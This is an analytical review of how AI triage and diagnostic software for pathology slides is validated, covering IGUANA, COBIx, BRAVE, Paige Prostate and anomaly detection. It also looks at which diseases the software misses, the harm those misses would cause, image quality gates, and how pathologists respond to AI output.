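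Accuracy on the two-way split does not test whether POLARIS could do this. Adenomas and normal tissue both belong in the no-review group, so mistaking an adenoma for normal tissue counts as a correct answer.

The choice also makes POLARIS hard to compare with the other programs. Graham and colleagues count a false negative when IGUANA clears an adenoma, but Julbø and colleagues count a success when POLARIS clears one with low-grade dysplasia. Both programs have a sensitivity of about 99%, but IGUANA's figure covers all abnormal slides, while POLARIS's covers only the few most serious ones.

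*Diagnostic performance of real-time characterization in artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* describes European standards that let endoscopists discard some polyps without sending them to a pathologist. The standards cover polyps of up to 5 millimetres in the lowest part of the bowel, and require endoscopists to judge them by eye with a sensitivity and specificity of at least 80%. They allow this because doctors must remove more than 2,000 tiny polyps to prevent one case of bowel cancer. POLARIS easily beats 80% for the dangerous polyps, but Julbø and colleagues define the no-review group by tissue type alone, without a size limit. A laboratory could combine the two criteria and leave a polyp unread only if it was both small and of a no-review tissue type.

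### Whose diagnosis is right?

Julbø and colleagues also checked whether POLARIS or the original report was wrong when the two disagreed. Three experienced pathologists reviewed the cases with the widest disagreements without knowing the software's results. They agreed with POLARIS rather than the original diagnosis in 92.5% of these cases.

This is good evidence that the archive contains mistakes and that software can find some of them. It is weaker evidence of POLARIS's overall accuracy, because the panel saw only the most extreme disagreements, where a mistake in the original report is a likely explanation. The panel would not have seen a slide that POLARIS scored just below the threshold and the original pathologist called high-risk.

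Checking only the disagreements also misses the errors that software and pathologists share. Suppose 100 slides show disease, but in 5 of them the signs are so faint that the pathologist and the software both call the slide normal. Nobody reviews those 5. If the software catches the other 95, researchers will report a sensitivity of 100% instead of 95%. Reviewing disagreements can raise the software's score but not lower it, because each disagreement either remains an error or becomes a correct answer.

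Patients' later outcomes would be a better reference. Oslo University Hospital plans to identify people in the UK screening programme who later developed bowel cancer, and to train software on their earlier polyps. This could show that some polyps pathologists called low-risk precede cancer unusually often, which a panel could not learn from the slides alone.

### The COBIx validation

The largest test of this kind is the validation of the large bowel tool COBIx. University Hospitals Coventry and Warwickshire NHS Trust's *COBIx* (2025), the latest version of the study protocol, describes a plan to collect 10,000 cases from ten UK sites, with about three specimens per case. Most cases come from archives, and 1,100 are new cases that laboratories enrol in sequence.

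The design corrects several weaknesses of the earlier studies. The researchers set the threshold beforehand on other slides, so they cannot tune it to the test slides. Specimens with trivial abnormalities stay in the test set and count as normal. Each site also searches its archive for rare conditions, such as amoebic infection and metastatic melanoma, because a random sample would contain almost none. The trust wants 30% of cases to come from patients of minority or unknown ethnicity.

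Laboratories still exclude faded or damaged slides and cases with missing slides or incomplete records, and they replace images that fail an automatic quality check. The results will therefore show how COBIx performs on good scans, and a laboratory would need to find out separately how many of its own scans are good enough.

A study pathologist reviews every specimen on enrolment, which should catch some errors in the original reports. But the same person may have written the original report, and sites may delegate the review to supervised trainees or medical students. A panel of at least three pathologists then examines only the specimens on which COBIx and the study pathologist disagree, so any disease that both miss will count as a correct normal result. The University of Warwick's *COBIx* page predicts that the software will detect small cancers that pathologists miss, and the panel's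 review should show how often that happens.

The protocol is ambiguous about which diagnosis the headline figures will be measured against. Its statistical plan takes the study pathologist's diagnosis as the gold standard, but elsewhere the panel's verdict is the "ground truth". The choice could noticeably affect the results, since an apparent error by COBIx can be counted as correct only if the panel's verdict is the standard.

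The trust originally defined success as a sensitivity and an NPV of at least 98% each. In March 2024, about three months after enrolment began, it lowered the thresholds to 95% for sensitivity and 90% for NPV. It had not yet done its interim analysis, so the change was not a response to disappointing results from the study. The protocol gives no reason for the change.

The old target may have been unattainable. At seven hospitals that the trust surveyed, 34.5% of large bowel biopsies were normal, compared with 58% of the archived Coventry slides. At the surveyed hospitals' rate, 1,000 biopsies would include 345 normal and 655 abnormal ones. Software with 98% sensitivity would miss 13 of the abnormal biopsies, so even if it cleared every normal one, its NPV would be only 96%.

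The new target is loose, however. Software that barely met it would miss 33 of the 655 abnormal specimens, and those 33 would make up a tenth of the specimens it cleared. A pathologist could hardly defend leaving the cleared slides unread unless most of the misses were trivial, and under this target a missed cancer counts the same as a missed patch of mild inflammation.

A fixed NPV target is also harder to meet at hospitals where fewer biopsies are normal. In Glasgow, 27% of large bowel biopsies were normal, so with 95% sensitivity COBIx could not reach an NPV above 88% there, even with no false positives. In Oxford, where 51% were normal, it could reach 95% under the same assumptions. The trust acknowledges that its mix of cases will be unrepresentative because it has deliberately added rare diseases.

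Under the protocol, the researchers would retrain COBIx on the first 40% of archived cases if sensitivity in those cases was below 94% or NPV was below 88%, then test the new version on other cases. Readers will need to check which version the final results describe.

The trust planned to have clinical results by the end of June 2026. The study's public registry entry, ISRCTN's *COBIx* (2024), gives a final enrolment of 10,594 and marks the study as completed. The entry, last edited on 17 June 2026, lists no results. Until results are published, the evidence for leaving bowel biopsies unread comes mainly from IGUANA and CAIMAN, which developers trained at one hospital and tested on about 1,500 slides from elsewhere.

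### Oesophagus and prostate

Barrett's oesophagus is a change in the lining of the gullet that sometimes leads to cancer. Doctors can test for it without an endoscope. The patient swallows a small sponge on a string, and the sponge collects cells as a nurse pulls it out. *Triage-driven diagnosis of Barrett's esophagus for early detection of esophageal adenocarcinoma using deep learning* (Gehrung et al., 2021) studied 4,662 slides from 2,331 patients in two clinical trials of this test. The software sorted patients into eight classes by how much each needed an expert's attention. If pathologists had left the low-priority classes to the software, their workload would have fallen by 57%, and accuracy would have been similar to that of experienced pathologists.

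A screening test for Barrett's esophagus uses two slides per patient, one stained with H&E and one with an antibody stain for the protein TFF3. In *Enabling large-scale screening of Barrett's esophagus using weakly supervised deep learning in histopathology*, Bouzid and colleagues (2024) trained a model to find Barrett's on the H&E slide alone. It did about as well as a model that used the antibody-stained slide. They calculated that a workflow combining software and pathologists would leave the pathologists with 48% of the reading.

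Sponge tests suit this kind of sorting better than bowel biopsies do. The laboratory is looking for one condition in a sponge test, whereas a bowel biopsy could show any of dozens of diseases. Pathologists can also describe fairly precisely what makes a sponge sample easy or hard.

The main question for a prostate biopsy is whether it contains cancer. In the Brazilian study by da Silva and colleagues, Paige Prostate wrongly flagged 27 benign biopsy parts as suspicious. About half of these showed atrophy, a shrinking of the glands that can look like cancer. The software also led pathologists to revise the diagnosis to cancer in four men. Da Silva and colleagues would have counted the correct flags in these men as false alarms if they had relied on the original reports.

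Software could also reduce the need for extra stains, with a pathologist still reading the slide. In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Prostate Cancer Diagnosis for Reduced Use of Immunohistochemistry*, Blilie and colleagues (2025) tested their model on archived prostate cores from three laboratories, using only cores for which the pathologist had needed immunohistochemistry (IHC) to reach a diagnosis. Based on the H&E slides alone, the model could have made IHC unnecessary for 44%, 42% and 21% of the cores from the three laboratories, without classifying any cancer as benign.

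This is a form of triage. The lack of misses is more impressive because all the cores were difficult. But a test on archived slides can't show whether pathologists would trust the software's result enough to skip the IHC stain. A pathologist who is uneasy about a few odd glands might order the stain anyway, in which case the software would save nothing.

### A breast model whose misses appeared later

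The breast tissue model BRAVE shows how perfect performance can decline. In *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adapted a general pathology model using 57,271 breast slides, then tested it on many tasks, including finding cancer in frozen sections. Laboratory staff freeze, cut and stain these sections within minutes while the surgeon waits. Freezing distorts the tissue, so the slides are harder to read than ordinary ones.

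In Xu and colleagues' own test set, BRAVE ruled out 68 of 101 cases without missing a cancer. However, they had chosen the threshold on that same set so that it would miss none. The NPV of 100% therefore follows from how they set the threshold, and is weak evidence of how BRAVE would perform on new patients. Even if they had fixed the threshold in advance, zero misses in 68 cases would be compatible with a true miss rate of around 4%.

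Xu and colleagues then applied the same threshold to 1,994 archived cases from three other centres. BRAVE ruled out 1,062 (53%) with an NPV of 98.9%, so about 12 of the 1,062 had cancer. The researchers next ran BRAVE on new patients at three centres without changing the thresholds. It ruled out 70% of the cancer-free frozen sections, and the NPV fell again, to 97.3%.

The drop was larger for needle biopsies taken before surgery. BRAVE's AUC for detecting cancer in the team's own biopsies was 1.000. Among new patients, it ruled out 77% of the cancer-free cases with an NPV of 95.3%, so about 1 in 21 of the biopsies it cleared contained cancer. Some of the decline could reflect a higher share of cancers among the new patients. Xu and colleagues describe these exclusions as safe, but that is hard to accept for biopsies, because a woman with a false normal result might get no follow-up.

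Leaving a frozen section unread carries much less risk than leaving a biopsy unread, provided a pathologist later reads the properly preserved tissue from the same operation in every case. The pathologist will probably find any cancer missed in the frozen section, although the patient may then need a second operation.

The savings also depended on the task. For lymph nodes, BRAVE could rule out 68.5% of cases at the outside centres. When it had to decide whether any cancer remained at the cut edge of the removed tissue, it could rule out only 8.8%. A few cancer cells at the edge are enough to change the answer, so software that has to be nearly certain there are none can rule out few cases.

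Xu and colleagues included difficult cases, such as those with slides distorted by freezing and those in which pathologists had deferred the diagnosis during surgery. But every case had a definite final diagnosis, which some cases in an ordinary laboratory never get.

### Naming the disease unaided

Under full automation, the software has to recognise abnormal tissue, identify the disease and often determine how advanced it is. It cannot refer difficult cases to anyone.

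*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, describes a program that sorted common bowel polyps into four types about as accurately as local pathologists did, on 238 slides from 24 institutions. According to the review, most of the program's errors were between types that look alike. It confused different kinds of adenoma with each other, and hyperplastic polyps with sessile serrated lesions, which are flat growths that can become cancer. Oslo University Hospital notes that even specialists find some polyp types hard to tell apart, so part of the program's disagreement with the labels comes from the labels themselves.

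BRAVE's results for breast cancer are more uneven. On surgical tissue, it distinguished the main tumour types with an AUC of 0.980 on the team's own slides and 0.949 on slides from an outside centre. Among new patients, it classed 79% of cases as clear-cut, with an NPV of 100% in that group. The other 21% would still go to a pathologist, so this result applies to triage. A fully automated system would have to diagnose those cases too, and they are presumably the hardest.

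Pathologists report more than the tumour type. For example, they look for cancer cells inside blood or lymph vessels, which suggest that the disease may spread. BRAVE's AUC for that task was 0.739, so given one tumour that had entered the vessels and one that had not, it would score the wrong one higher about a quarter of the time. Its AUC for tumour stage, which depends mostly on size, was 0.825. Software can't measure a whole tumour from a slide that contains only part of it, so some of these weaknesses may persist however good the models become at reading images.

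Developers have few examples of rare diseases for training software. *Artificial intelligence (AI) capable of identifying uncommon gastrointestinal pathologies* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study in which Dippel and colleagues tested whether software could detect uncommon diseases in stomach and bowel biopsies without training on them. The best model detected unfamiliar cancers with high accuracy but missed some subtle changes.

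That ability would make rule-out screening safer, because the software could send unusual-looking slides to a pathologist. It would not be enough for an AI-only report, because a clinician who learns only that a biopsy contains something unfamiliar still doesn't know whether the patient needs antibiotics, surgery or chemotherapy.

COBIx will not settle the matter either, because it only sorts abnormal specimens into four broad categories, according to whether they contain a growth and whether they are urgent. Lymphoma, a cancer of immune cells, falls in the same category as ordinary bowel cancer, although the two need different treatment. A pathologist would still have to make the diagnosis even if COBIx scored perfectly in the validation.

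## What the software misses and what the misses would have cost

Evans and colleagues went back to the Coventry slides that IGUANA had wrongly labelled normal. They worked out what was on each slide and asked what would have happened to the patient if no pathologist had opened it.

### What was on the slides

IGUANA labelled 230 slides normal that the study pathologist had recorded as abnormal. Evans and colleagues excluded 10 of them, some because they came from the end of the small bowel, which IGUANA does not cover, and others because they were normal slides miscoded as abnormal. The remaining 220 slides came from 164 patients. A consultant gastrointestinal pathologist and a trainee each reviewed them, except for two whose images they could not retrieve, so the table covers 218.

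| What the slide showed | Slides |
|---|---|
| Active or chronic inflammation, some with granulomas | 109 |
| Microscopic colitis | 21 |
| Definite polyp | 44 |
| Possible polyp | 16 |
| Normal tissue or a trivial change | 10 |
| Abnormal fragment, possibly from another specimen | 4 |
| Cancer | 1 |
| Other, such as ulceration or spirochaetosis | 13 |

Of the 44 definite polyps, 31 were hyperplastic and 13 were adenomas with low-grade dysplasia. Microscopic colitis causes watery diarrhoea. The one definite cancer was a signet-ring adenocarcinoma, an uncommon type in which a large drop of mucus pushes each cell's nucleus to one side.

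About one in seven of these slides may not be errors. The reviewers considered 10 of them normal or nearly so, suspected contamination on 4, and would have wanted deeper slices before diagnosing polyps on another 16. A pathologist can order those slices, but IGUANA has to label the slide from the existing image.

### How much harm would have followed

Clinicians then read the patients' records and graded each miss on a five-point scale that the Royal College of Pathologists uses to review pathologists' errors. The lowest grade means no impact on care. "Minimal" harm includes a delay of less than three months, and "minor" harm includes a longer delay. "Moderate" harm means moderate illness, and "major" harm means severe illness, the loss of an organ or death.

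IGUANA had processed every colonoscopy specimen for 129 patients, so the clinicians could judge the effect on the patient as a whole. They concluded that 114 (88.4%) would have come to no harm, ten would have suffered minimal harm, three minor, one moderate and one major. Of the 15 who would have been harmed, 11 would have started treatment late. Six of the 15 had active or chronic inflammation and five had microscopic colitis.

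The clinicians recorded 117 reasons why a miss would have done no harm. In 40 instances, IGUANA had flagged the abnormality in another biopsy from the same patient. In 39, the miss was a low-risk polyp that the endoscopist had already removed and that needed nothing further. In another 18, the finding was too slight to change the patient's care. Ten patients were already on the right treatment, and three had started it because of what the endoscopist saw.

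Fifteen harmed patients out of 2,080 is about 0.7%. If the 34 patients whose cases the clinicians could not fully judge had been harmed at the same rate, the total would be about 0.9%. One case of major harm is too few to give a dependable rate. By the method used earlier for audits, that one case is compatible with a true rate as high as 1 in 440.

### Does the 88.4% hold up?

Evans and colleagues reviewed IGUANA at a setting that missed 220 (10.4%) of the abnormal slides and would have left about 60% of all slides unread. At the 99% sensitivity that Graham and colleagues propose for screening, IGUANA would have missed about 21 abnormal slides and left 32% of all slides unread. The harm figures therefore apply to the setting that would have left about 60% unread.

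Lowering the threshold would almost certainly harm fewer patients, but the share of misses that are harmless could rise or fall. The first slides recovered would be those that scored just below the old threshold. If the signet-ring cancer had a very low score, it would be among the last recovered and would make up a larger share of the remaining misses. Finding out would require grading the misses again at the threshold a laboratory intends to use.

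The result also depends heavily on patients having several biopsies. When the clinicians judged each slide as if it were the patient's only one, 57.1% of the misses would have caused some harm, mostly minimal. Among the patients they could assess in full, only 27 of 177 missed slides (15%) belonged to someone who would have been harmed. Evans and colleagues call the 57.1% inflated, which is fair for a patient with six biopsies, but it is the better guide for a patient with one. A hospital whose endoscopists take fewer samples than Coventry's should therefore expect more harm from the same software.

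Some of the grading relied on hindsight. In two cases the clinicians recorded no harm because the symptoms had gone away on their own, which nobody could have known when the report went out. They also had to estimate delays that never happened, since every patient had received a pathologist's report. Someone with a false normal result might come back in six weeks or in two years, and the harm grade depends on the length of that delay.

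A false normal report could also undo one of the protections, because a clinician who has started treatment based on the endoscopy might stop it after reading that the biopsy was normal. Evans and Snead (2024) point out in *Understanding the errors made by artificial intelligence algorithms in histopathology* that the harm from a wrong report depends on how the clinician responds, and that clinicians sometimes catch the error themselves.

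The reviewing pathologists knew the original diagnosis, which probably made them more likely to find the abnormality that the first pathologist had reported, and so to confirm that IGUANA was wrong. The harm grades are more open to bias in IGUANA's favour, because three of the review's seven authors had also worked on IGUANA, including Simon Graham, who is affiliated with the company Histofy. The grades would be more convincing if clinicians from outside the project had graded a mixture of software and human errors without knowing which was which.

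Pathologists make errors too, and most of their errors also do little harm. Evans and Snead describe a study of prostate biopsies by Kronz and colleagues, who found 87 errors among 3,251 patients. Correcting 15 would definitely have changed the patient's care, and correcting 17 more might have. That is between 0.5% and 1% of patients, close to the figure for IGUANA. But the organs and the definitions of harm differ. A review of 116 studies of pathologists' errors found 81 definitions of a major error. IGUANA's total also leaves out any disease that the pathologist missed too.

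### When the endoscopy is normal too

Microscopic colitis deserves more attention than its 21 slides suggest, because the endoscopist is unlikely to catch a case the software misses. *Current Evidence, Diagnostic Challenges, and Contemporary Management of Lymphocytic Colitis* reports that the bowel can look entirely normal in lymphocytic colitis, one of the two main forms, and advises endoscopists to take biopsies even when they see nothing wrong.

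In the COBIx plan, the endoscopist's normal findings act as a second check before an AI-only report. This is sensible for most diseases but adds almost nothing for microscopic colitis, because the colon usually looks normal to the endoscopist. About one in ten patients with chronic watery diarrhoea has the disease, according to *Number of intraepithelial lymphocytes and presence of a subepithelial band*. A laboratory could reduce the risk of missing it by sending every biopsy taken for diarrhoea to a pathologist, though this would save less time.

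Pathologists diagnose lymphocytic colitis when they find at least 20 lymphocytes, a kind of immune cell, for every 100 cells in the surface lining. IGUANA measures the glands and the tissue between them, which may explain why it does poorly on this condition.

### Why the software missed them

The reviewers' most common explanation for a miss was that the abnormality occupied only a small part of the slide. In one adenoma, IGUANA correctly marked a small area of dysplasia, but the rest of the tissue was normal, and the combined result for the slide was also normal. On another slide, the dysplastic fragment was so small that IGUANA left it out of its map of the glands. Developers would need to improve how the program combines results to fix the first fault, and make it include every piece of tissue to fix the second.

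Other misses were unusual forms of a familiar disease. IGUANA identifies hyperplastic polyps largely by their saw-toothed glands, but 11 of the 31 it missed were of a variety with few or no such teeth. The signet-ring cancer is a similar case. Evans and colleagues call this hidden stratification, where a program does badly on one subtype but the average for all slides with the same label hides the problem. A program that always misses a type making up 1 in 100 cancers can still have a sensitivity of 99% for cancer.

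IGUANA also could not recognise some abnormalities. Eighteen of the missed slides contained granulomas, clusters of immune cells that can be a sign of Crohn's disease or an infection. IGUANA's training had not covered them, and in one example it classed the cells as ordinary supporting tissue. Its gland measurements do not capture spirochaetosis or ulceration either.

IGUANA missed some slides with mild inflammation, as one would expect, but it also missed some whose inflammation it should have been able to measure. Evans and colleagues have no explanation for the latter misses.

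Software can miss obvious abnormalities as well as slight or strange ones. Villiamsson, Fornstedt and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of basal cell carcinoma on whole-slide images from Mohs micrographic surgery*, trained a program to find a common skin cancer in frozen sections. At their own hospital in Gothenburg it missed 1 of 113 tumours, a very small one. In Helsinki it missed 5 of 41, which were also tiny and often lay in scar tissue or a fold. In Nijmegen it missed 22 of 114, and in 16 of those 22 the tumour was obvious to an expert.

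Villiamsson and colleagues suspect differences in the scanner, the way staff cut the tissue and the age of the slides. Accuracy in Nijmegen was still 92%, a figure that does not show the change in the kind of error. Evans and colleagues graded the misses from Coventry only, where Graham and colleagues had also trained IGUANA. Its overall accuracy held up at other sites, but its misses there may have been more serious.

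### Diseases too rare to train on

Developers could add granulomas to the training slides, but they can't do the same for every disease. In the stomach and bowel biopsies that Dippel, Prenißl and colleagues (2024) collected for *AI-based Anomaly Detection for Clinical-Grade Histopathological Diagnostics*, the ten most common findings made up about 90% of cases, and 56 other diseases made up the remaining 10%. For some of these diseases, two decades of archives at a large Berlin hospital yielded only one slide.

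Dippel and colleagues therefore tried anomaly detection, in which a program learns what is common and flags anything that departs from it. They trained one version on common findings from the stomach and another on those from the colon. Each version learned to distinguish these findings from tissue from other organs, such as the prostate, kidney and liver, without any examples of the rare diseases. The program then gave each tile of a new slide an anomaly score and averaged the highest-scoring tenth of the tiles to get the slide's score.

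The AUC for detecting rare diseases was 0.95 in the stomach and 0.91 in the colon. On slides from Munich, digitized with a different scanner, it was 0.945 and 0.859. Cancers stood out most clearly, including lymphomas and melanomas that had spread from elsewhere.

With the threshold set to catch every rare disease, the program could clear 36% of stomach biopsies but only 4% of colon biopsies. Six of the 100 rare-disease slides from the colon explain much of the difference. Three showed a harmless brown pigment, and three showed spirochaetosis, which pathologists usually need a special stain to see. Without those six slides, the program could have cleared 22% of colon biopsies.

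Dippel and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that up to a third of biopsies with common findings could receive an automatic diagnosis with no risk of missing a rarer disease. They had only 100 rare-disease slides for each organ and chose the threshold on the same slides, as Xu and colleagues did with BRAVE. Frederick Klauschen, one of the study's leaders, gives a similar estimate of a quarter to a third of cases in LMU's *AI in medicine*, which fits the stomach much better than the colon.

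A cleared slide here may still be abnormal, because the program rules out only rare diseases. Of the 961 stomach slides with common findings, 230 were normal and the rest showed some form of gastritis. A laboratory would still need a second program or a pathologist to identify which common finding was present.

Dippel and colleagues' program shares some of IGUANA's weak spots, although it works in a completely different way. They list microscopic colitis and spirochaetosis among the changes it handles badly. Small abnormalities could also be a problem. On a slide with 1,000 tiles, the score averages the top 100, so five highly abnormal tiles would be only a twentieth of the tiles averaged. *Quantitative Benchmarking of Anomaly Detection Methods in Digital Pathology* (2025), a comparison of 23 methods, describes a blurry boundary between normal and abnormal as characteristic of pathology images,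 and anomaly detection does not remove it.

### Tissue that never reaches the program

The misses so far involved tissue that the software had mostly analysed. Software can also miss disease because the image is poor or leaves out part of the tissue. Only 6 of the 218 Coventry slides were of poor quality, with blur, folds or overly thick tissue. Such faults matter more in other collections. In *An international multi-institutional validation study of the algorithm for prostate cancer detection*, Tolkach, Ovtcharov and colleagues (2023) looked for a pattern among the tumours their program missed in a set of 5,922 slides, but found only poor cutting or staining and mechanical damage in some of them. The program flagged another slide from every affected patient, so it missed no patient's cancer entirely.

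Before analysing a slide, most programs separate tissue from empty glass and discard the glass. Any tissue that this step mistakes for glass goes unanalysed. *The impact of tissue detection on diagnostic artificial intelligence algorithms* (Boman, Mulliqi and colleagues, 2025) compared a simple contrast-based method with a trained AI model on about 27,000 prostate slides. On 116 slides, the simple method found no tissue at all where the AI model found some. The reverse happened on 2 slides, and both methods failed on 22. One Polish hospital supplied 79 of the 116, so a laboratory with unusual-looking slides could have a much higher failure rate than the average.

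A program can easily flag a slide on which it detects no tissue, but it is harder to notice when it misses only part of the tissue. Boman and colleagues ran the same cancer-grading program after each of two tissue-detection methods. The grade differed on 120 of 3,459 malignant slides (3.5%), although overall accuracy was about the same. They expect such errors to go unnoticed unless the software warns of a fault or shows the pathologist which tissue it used.

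The scanner can leave tissue out even earlier. *An equivalency and efficiency study for one year digital pathology* describes an academic laboratory where the scanner's tissue finder sometimes missed very small or very pale pieces. In one month, pathologists there reported 29 of 20,635 slides for low quality. They also requested the original glass for 18 slides, three of them because tissue lay outside the scanned area. Under rule-out screening, a pathologist would never open many of these slides, so nobody would report the problems.

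A slide can also be sharp but of a kind the software wasn't built to read. The small-bowel slides that Evans and colleagues excluded from IGUANA's errors would still arrive in a working laboratory, since endoscopists often sample the small and large bowel in one procedure. Software may give no sign that a slide is outside its range. Dippel and colleagues cite work by Dolezal and colleagues in which software built to tell two types of lung cancer apart was given slides of other cancers and confidently assigned 21.5% of them to one of the two types.

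### Quality gates

A quality gate is a program that checks each scanned image before anyone relies on it. Images that fail are rescanned or sent to a member of staff. Browning, Jesus and colleagues (2024) tested a quality gate called PathProfiler for three weeks in Oxford (*Artificial Intelligence-Based Quality Assessment of Histopathology Whole-Slide Images within a Clinical Workflow*). The program gave each slide a usability score from 0 to 1, and staff cleaned and rescanned those that scored 0.4 or less.

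PathProfiler flagged 26 of 574 prostate biopsy slides (4.5%). A pathologist judged that 14 of the 26 had faults severe enough to affect diagnosis, nearly all of them focus problems. All 26 improved after one or two rescans, and the flagged cases spent no longer in the laboratory than the others.

The software did much worse on tissue it had not been trained on. Of the 83 slides it flagged across all specimen types, 49 came from larger pieces removed at surgery, and none of those 49 had a severe fault. A quality gate may therefore need a separate check for specimen type.

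Browning and colleagues did not measure how many bad slides PathProfiler let through, the most important number for rule-out screening, because they did not want to give busy pathologists extra work. They suggest lowering the cut-off to about 0.2, which would reduce needless rescans. This suits a laboratory where a pathologist opens every slide and can spot what PathProfiler misses, but a laboratory that leaves slides unread would have reason to keep the cut-off high.

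Quality-control gates can handle the volume of slides. In *GrandQC adaptation as an artificial intelligence tool for quantitative artifact detection*, an open-source program took a median of 24 seconds per slide on one day's 544 biopsy slides. According to ReachMD's *AI Quality Control Deployment Reshapes Whole-Slide Workflow* (2026), a commercial gate called AIRAQc processed about 95,000 images in a month at a large cancer centre. In an earlier trial there, 8% of 4,250 slides had significant defects, mostly blur and missing tissue, that AIRAQc found and technicians' usual partial checks would not have caught.

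That 8% is more than fifty times the rate at which pathologists reported poor slides in the academic laboratory. Part of the gap must come from differences in how the laboratories defined a defect. Browning and colleagues also suggest that pathologists who see a blurred image tend to check the glass slide without reporting the fault. Diagnostic software works only from the image, so pathologists' reports are a poor guide to how many defective images it will receive.

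The AIRAQc deployment did not test whether catching the defects prevented diagnostic errors. It also counted blur and missing tissue as significant only above a threshold of 6%, but smaller defects can hide the kind of small abnormalities that IGUANA missed most often. If 3% of a biopsy is out of focus, the image can pass even if the only abnormal gland is in the blurred part.

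## Experiments on how AI output and case mix change a reader's judgement

In a second read, a concurrent read or triage, a pathologist opens every slide and can overrule the software. This protects patients only if pathologists overrule it when it is wrong. Researchers test whether they do by having the same people read the same slides with and without AI output. Average accuracy usually improves in these experiments because the software is right about most slides, so researchers have to separately analyse the slides it gets wrong.

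### A second read of prostate biopsies

In *Clinical Validation of Artificial Intelligence-Augmented Pathology Diagnosis Demonstrates Significant Gains* (2023), Raciti, Sue and colleagues tested Paige Prostate as a second read. Eighteen pathologists took part and 16 finished. Each judged 610 slides, 190 of which showed cancer or tissue suspicious for it. They gave an answer for each slide, then immediately saw the software's output and answered again. They could choose "cancer", "no cancer" or "defer", which meant they wanted an extra stain, deeper slices or a colleague's opinion.

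With the software, pathologists' average sensitivity rose from 88.7% to 96.6%, and their specificity from 97.3% to 98.0%. The software alone had a sensitivity of 97.4% and a specificity of 94.8%. Pathologists using it therefore found almost as many cancers as it did, with fewer than half as many false alarms.

Raciti and colleagues counted every deferral as correct because the extra tests would probably have led to the right diagnosis, and this choice greatly affects the result. Pathologists changed their answer in 797 of 9,760 pairs of readings, and the published counts allow a breakdown of these changes.

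| Answer before the output | Answer after the output | Readings |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Deferred | 267 |
| Wrong | Right | 74 |
| Deferred | Right | 288 |
| Right | Deferred | 114 |
| Deferred | Wrong | 35 |
| Right | Wrong | 19 |

Of the 341 wrong answers that the study counts as corrected, 267 became deferrals. The software mostly made pathologists doubt a wrong answer, and they would still have needed other tests to reach the right one. That doubt is useful, but the extra tests require time and stains. The total number of deferrals rose by 58.

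The table also shows that pathologists were easiest to mislead when they had first deferred, meaning they were about to ask for more information. They rarely changed a correct answer to a wrong one, but 35 deferrals became wrong answers, nearly all matching the software's output. Seeing that output convinced these pathologists that they didn't need more information.

The pathologists always read unaided first, with no break before the second reading, so some of the gain could have come from reading the slides twice. The software's label was correct in all 341 corrections, which suggests that rereading alone contributed little. But nobody reread the slides without the software's output, so the study can't separate the effect of the software from the effect of rereading.

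Raciti and colleagues also chose hard slides. Nearly half of the 190 had either a tumour no more than half a millimetre across or cancer confined to the ducts. An ordinary workload has fewer cancers this easy to miss, so the gain would probably be smaller. The pathologists had one slide per case and no clinical history. Paige funded the study and employed most of its authors.

The FDA evaluated data on 527 slides read by 16 pathologists. According to MedTech Dive, cancer detection improved by 7.3% with the software, and the reading of benign slides did not change. MedTech Dive also reports that the study did not assess patients' final diagnoses.

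### Time, stains and second opinions

Raciti and colleagues did not measure reading time. Eloy and colleagues did in their prostate study, and they also counted requests for IHC and second opinions. With Paige Prostate, pathologists asked for 24.7% less IHC in cancer cases, 17.3% less in other cases, and 39.2% fewer second opinions. In Raciti's study, deferrals rose slightly instead, perhaps because its slides included so many tiny cancers. The pathologists in Eloy's study had also seen the slides before, which could have made them more confident.

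A smaller experiment avoided the fixed order. Paige's *Artificial Intelligence Helps Pathologists Increase Diagnostic Accuracy* reports that three pathologists read 167 lymph node slides with and without AI, in random order and with a break in between. With AI, average reading time fell from 129 to 58 seconds per slide, and sensitivity rose from 74.5% to 93.5% for two of the three pathologists. Because only three pathologists took part, the figures could easily be very different for another group.

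Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in an experiment with professional radiologists that AI predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own findings. Agarwal and colleagues argue that unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, hospitals should give most cases to either a radiologist alone or AI alone, rather than to a radiologist assisted by AI.

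The best arrangement may depend on the task. In *Artificial intelligence assistance significantly improves Gleason grading of prostate biopsies by pathologists*, 14 readers graded 160 biopsies, and as a group they did better with AI than without it, and better than the software alone. Grading is a matter of judgement, and pathologists often disagree about it, so a consistent second opinion may be especially helpful.

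### When the output is wrong

Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, examined how pathologists read the slides their software got wrong. Eight pathologists in France read 115 biopsies from the larynx with and without AI, in random order and at least two weeks apart. The reads with AI were concurrent, so the pathologists saw the software's diagnosis and a confidence score as they read each slide, and they could switch on a heat map.

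Sensitivity for invasive cancer rose from 82.7% to 88.8%. Over 312 readings of cancer slides, misses fell from 54 to about 35. The software had also missed the cancer in 19 of the 35. These 19 misses came from only six slides, some with crushed or awkwardly cut tissue and one with cancer growing under a normal surface.

In five of the 19 readings, the pathologist had found the cancer when working unaided. The software therefore prevented many more misses than it caused. It may not have caused all five, since pathologists sometimes change their minds when they reread a difficult slide.

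The software had given all six slides a low confidence score, but the less experienced pathologists followed its output anyway, calling some cancers low-grade or normal. Specialists also misdiagnosed some of these slides, but as high-grade dysplasia, a less dangerous mistake. Written instructions and a video tutorial had not been enough to make the less experienced readers use the score.

Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, tried to measure how often such errors happen. They asked 28 pathologists, trainees and other pathology staff to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each image. Each person judged 20 images unaided, then again two weeks later with an AI estimate on screen. Half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

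AI reduced the average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Laboratories use these estimates to decide whether a sample has enough tumour for a genetic test, and one common method needs at least 25%. Judged against that cut-off, however, the decisions got slightly worse with AI, as 29 changed from wrong to right and 38 from right to wrong.

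Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of about 7%, which is the 38 harmful changes divided by all 560 AI-assisted estimates. Automation bias was impossible in many of those estimates, because the software was right or the person had already been wrong. The rate must have been higher among the estimates where it was possible. But nobody repeated the task without AI, and some people would have crossed the 25% line anyway. The software was also accurate on only about half of the images, which makes it less reliable than a commercial product should be.

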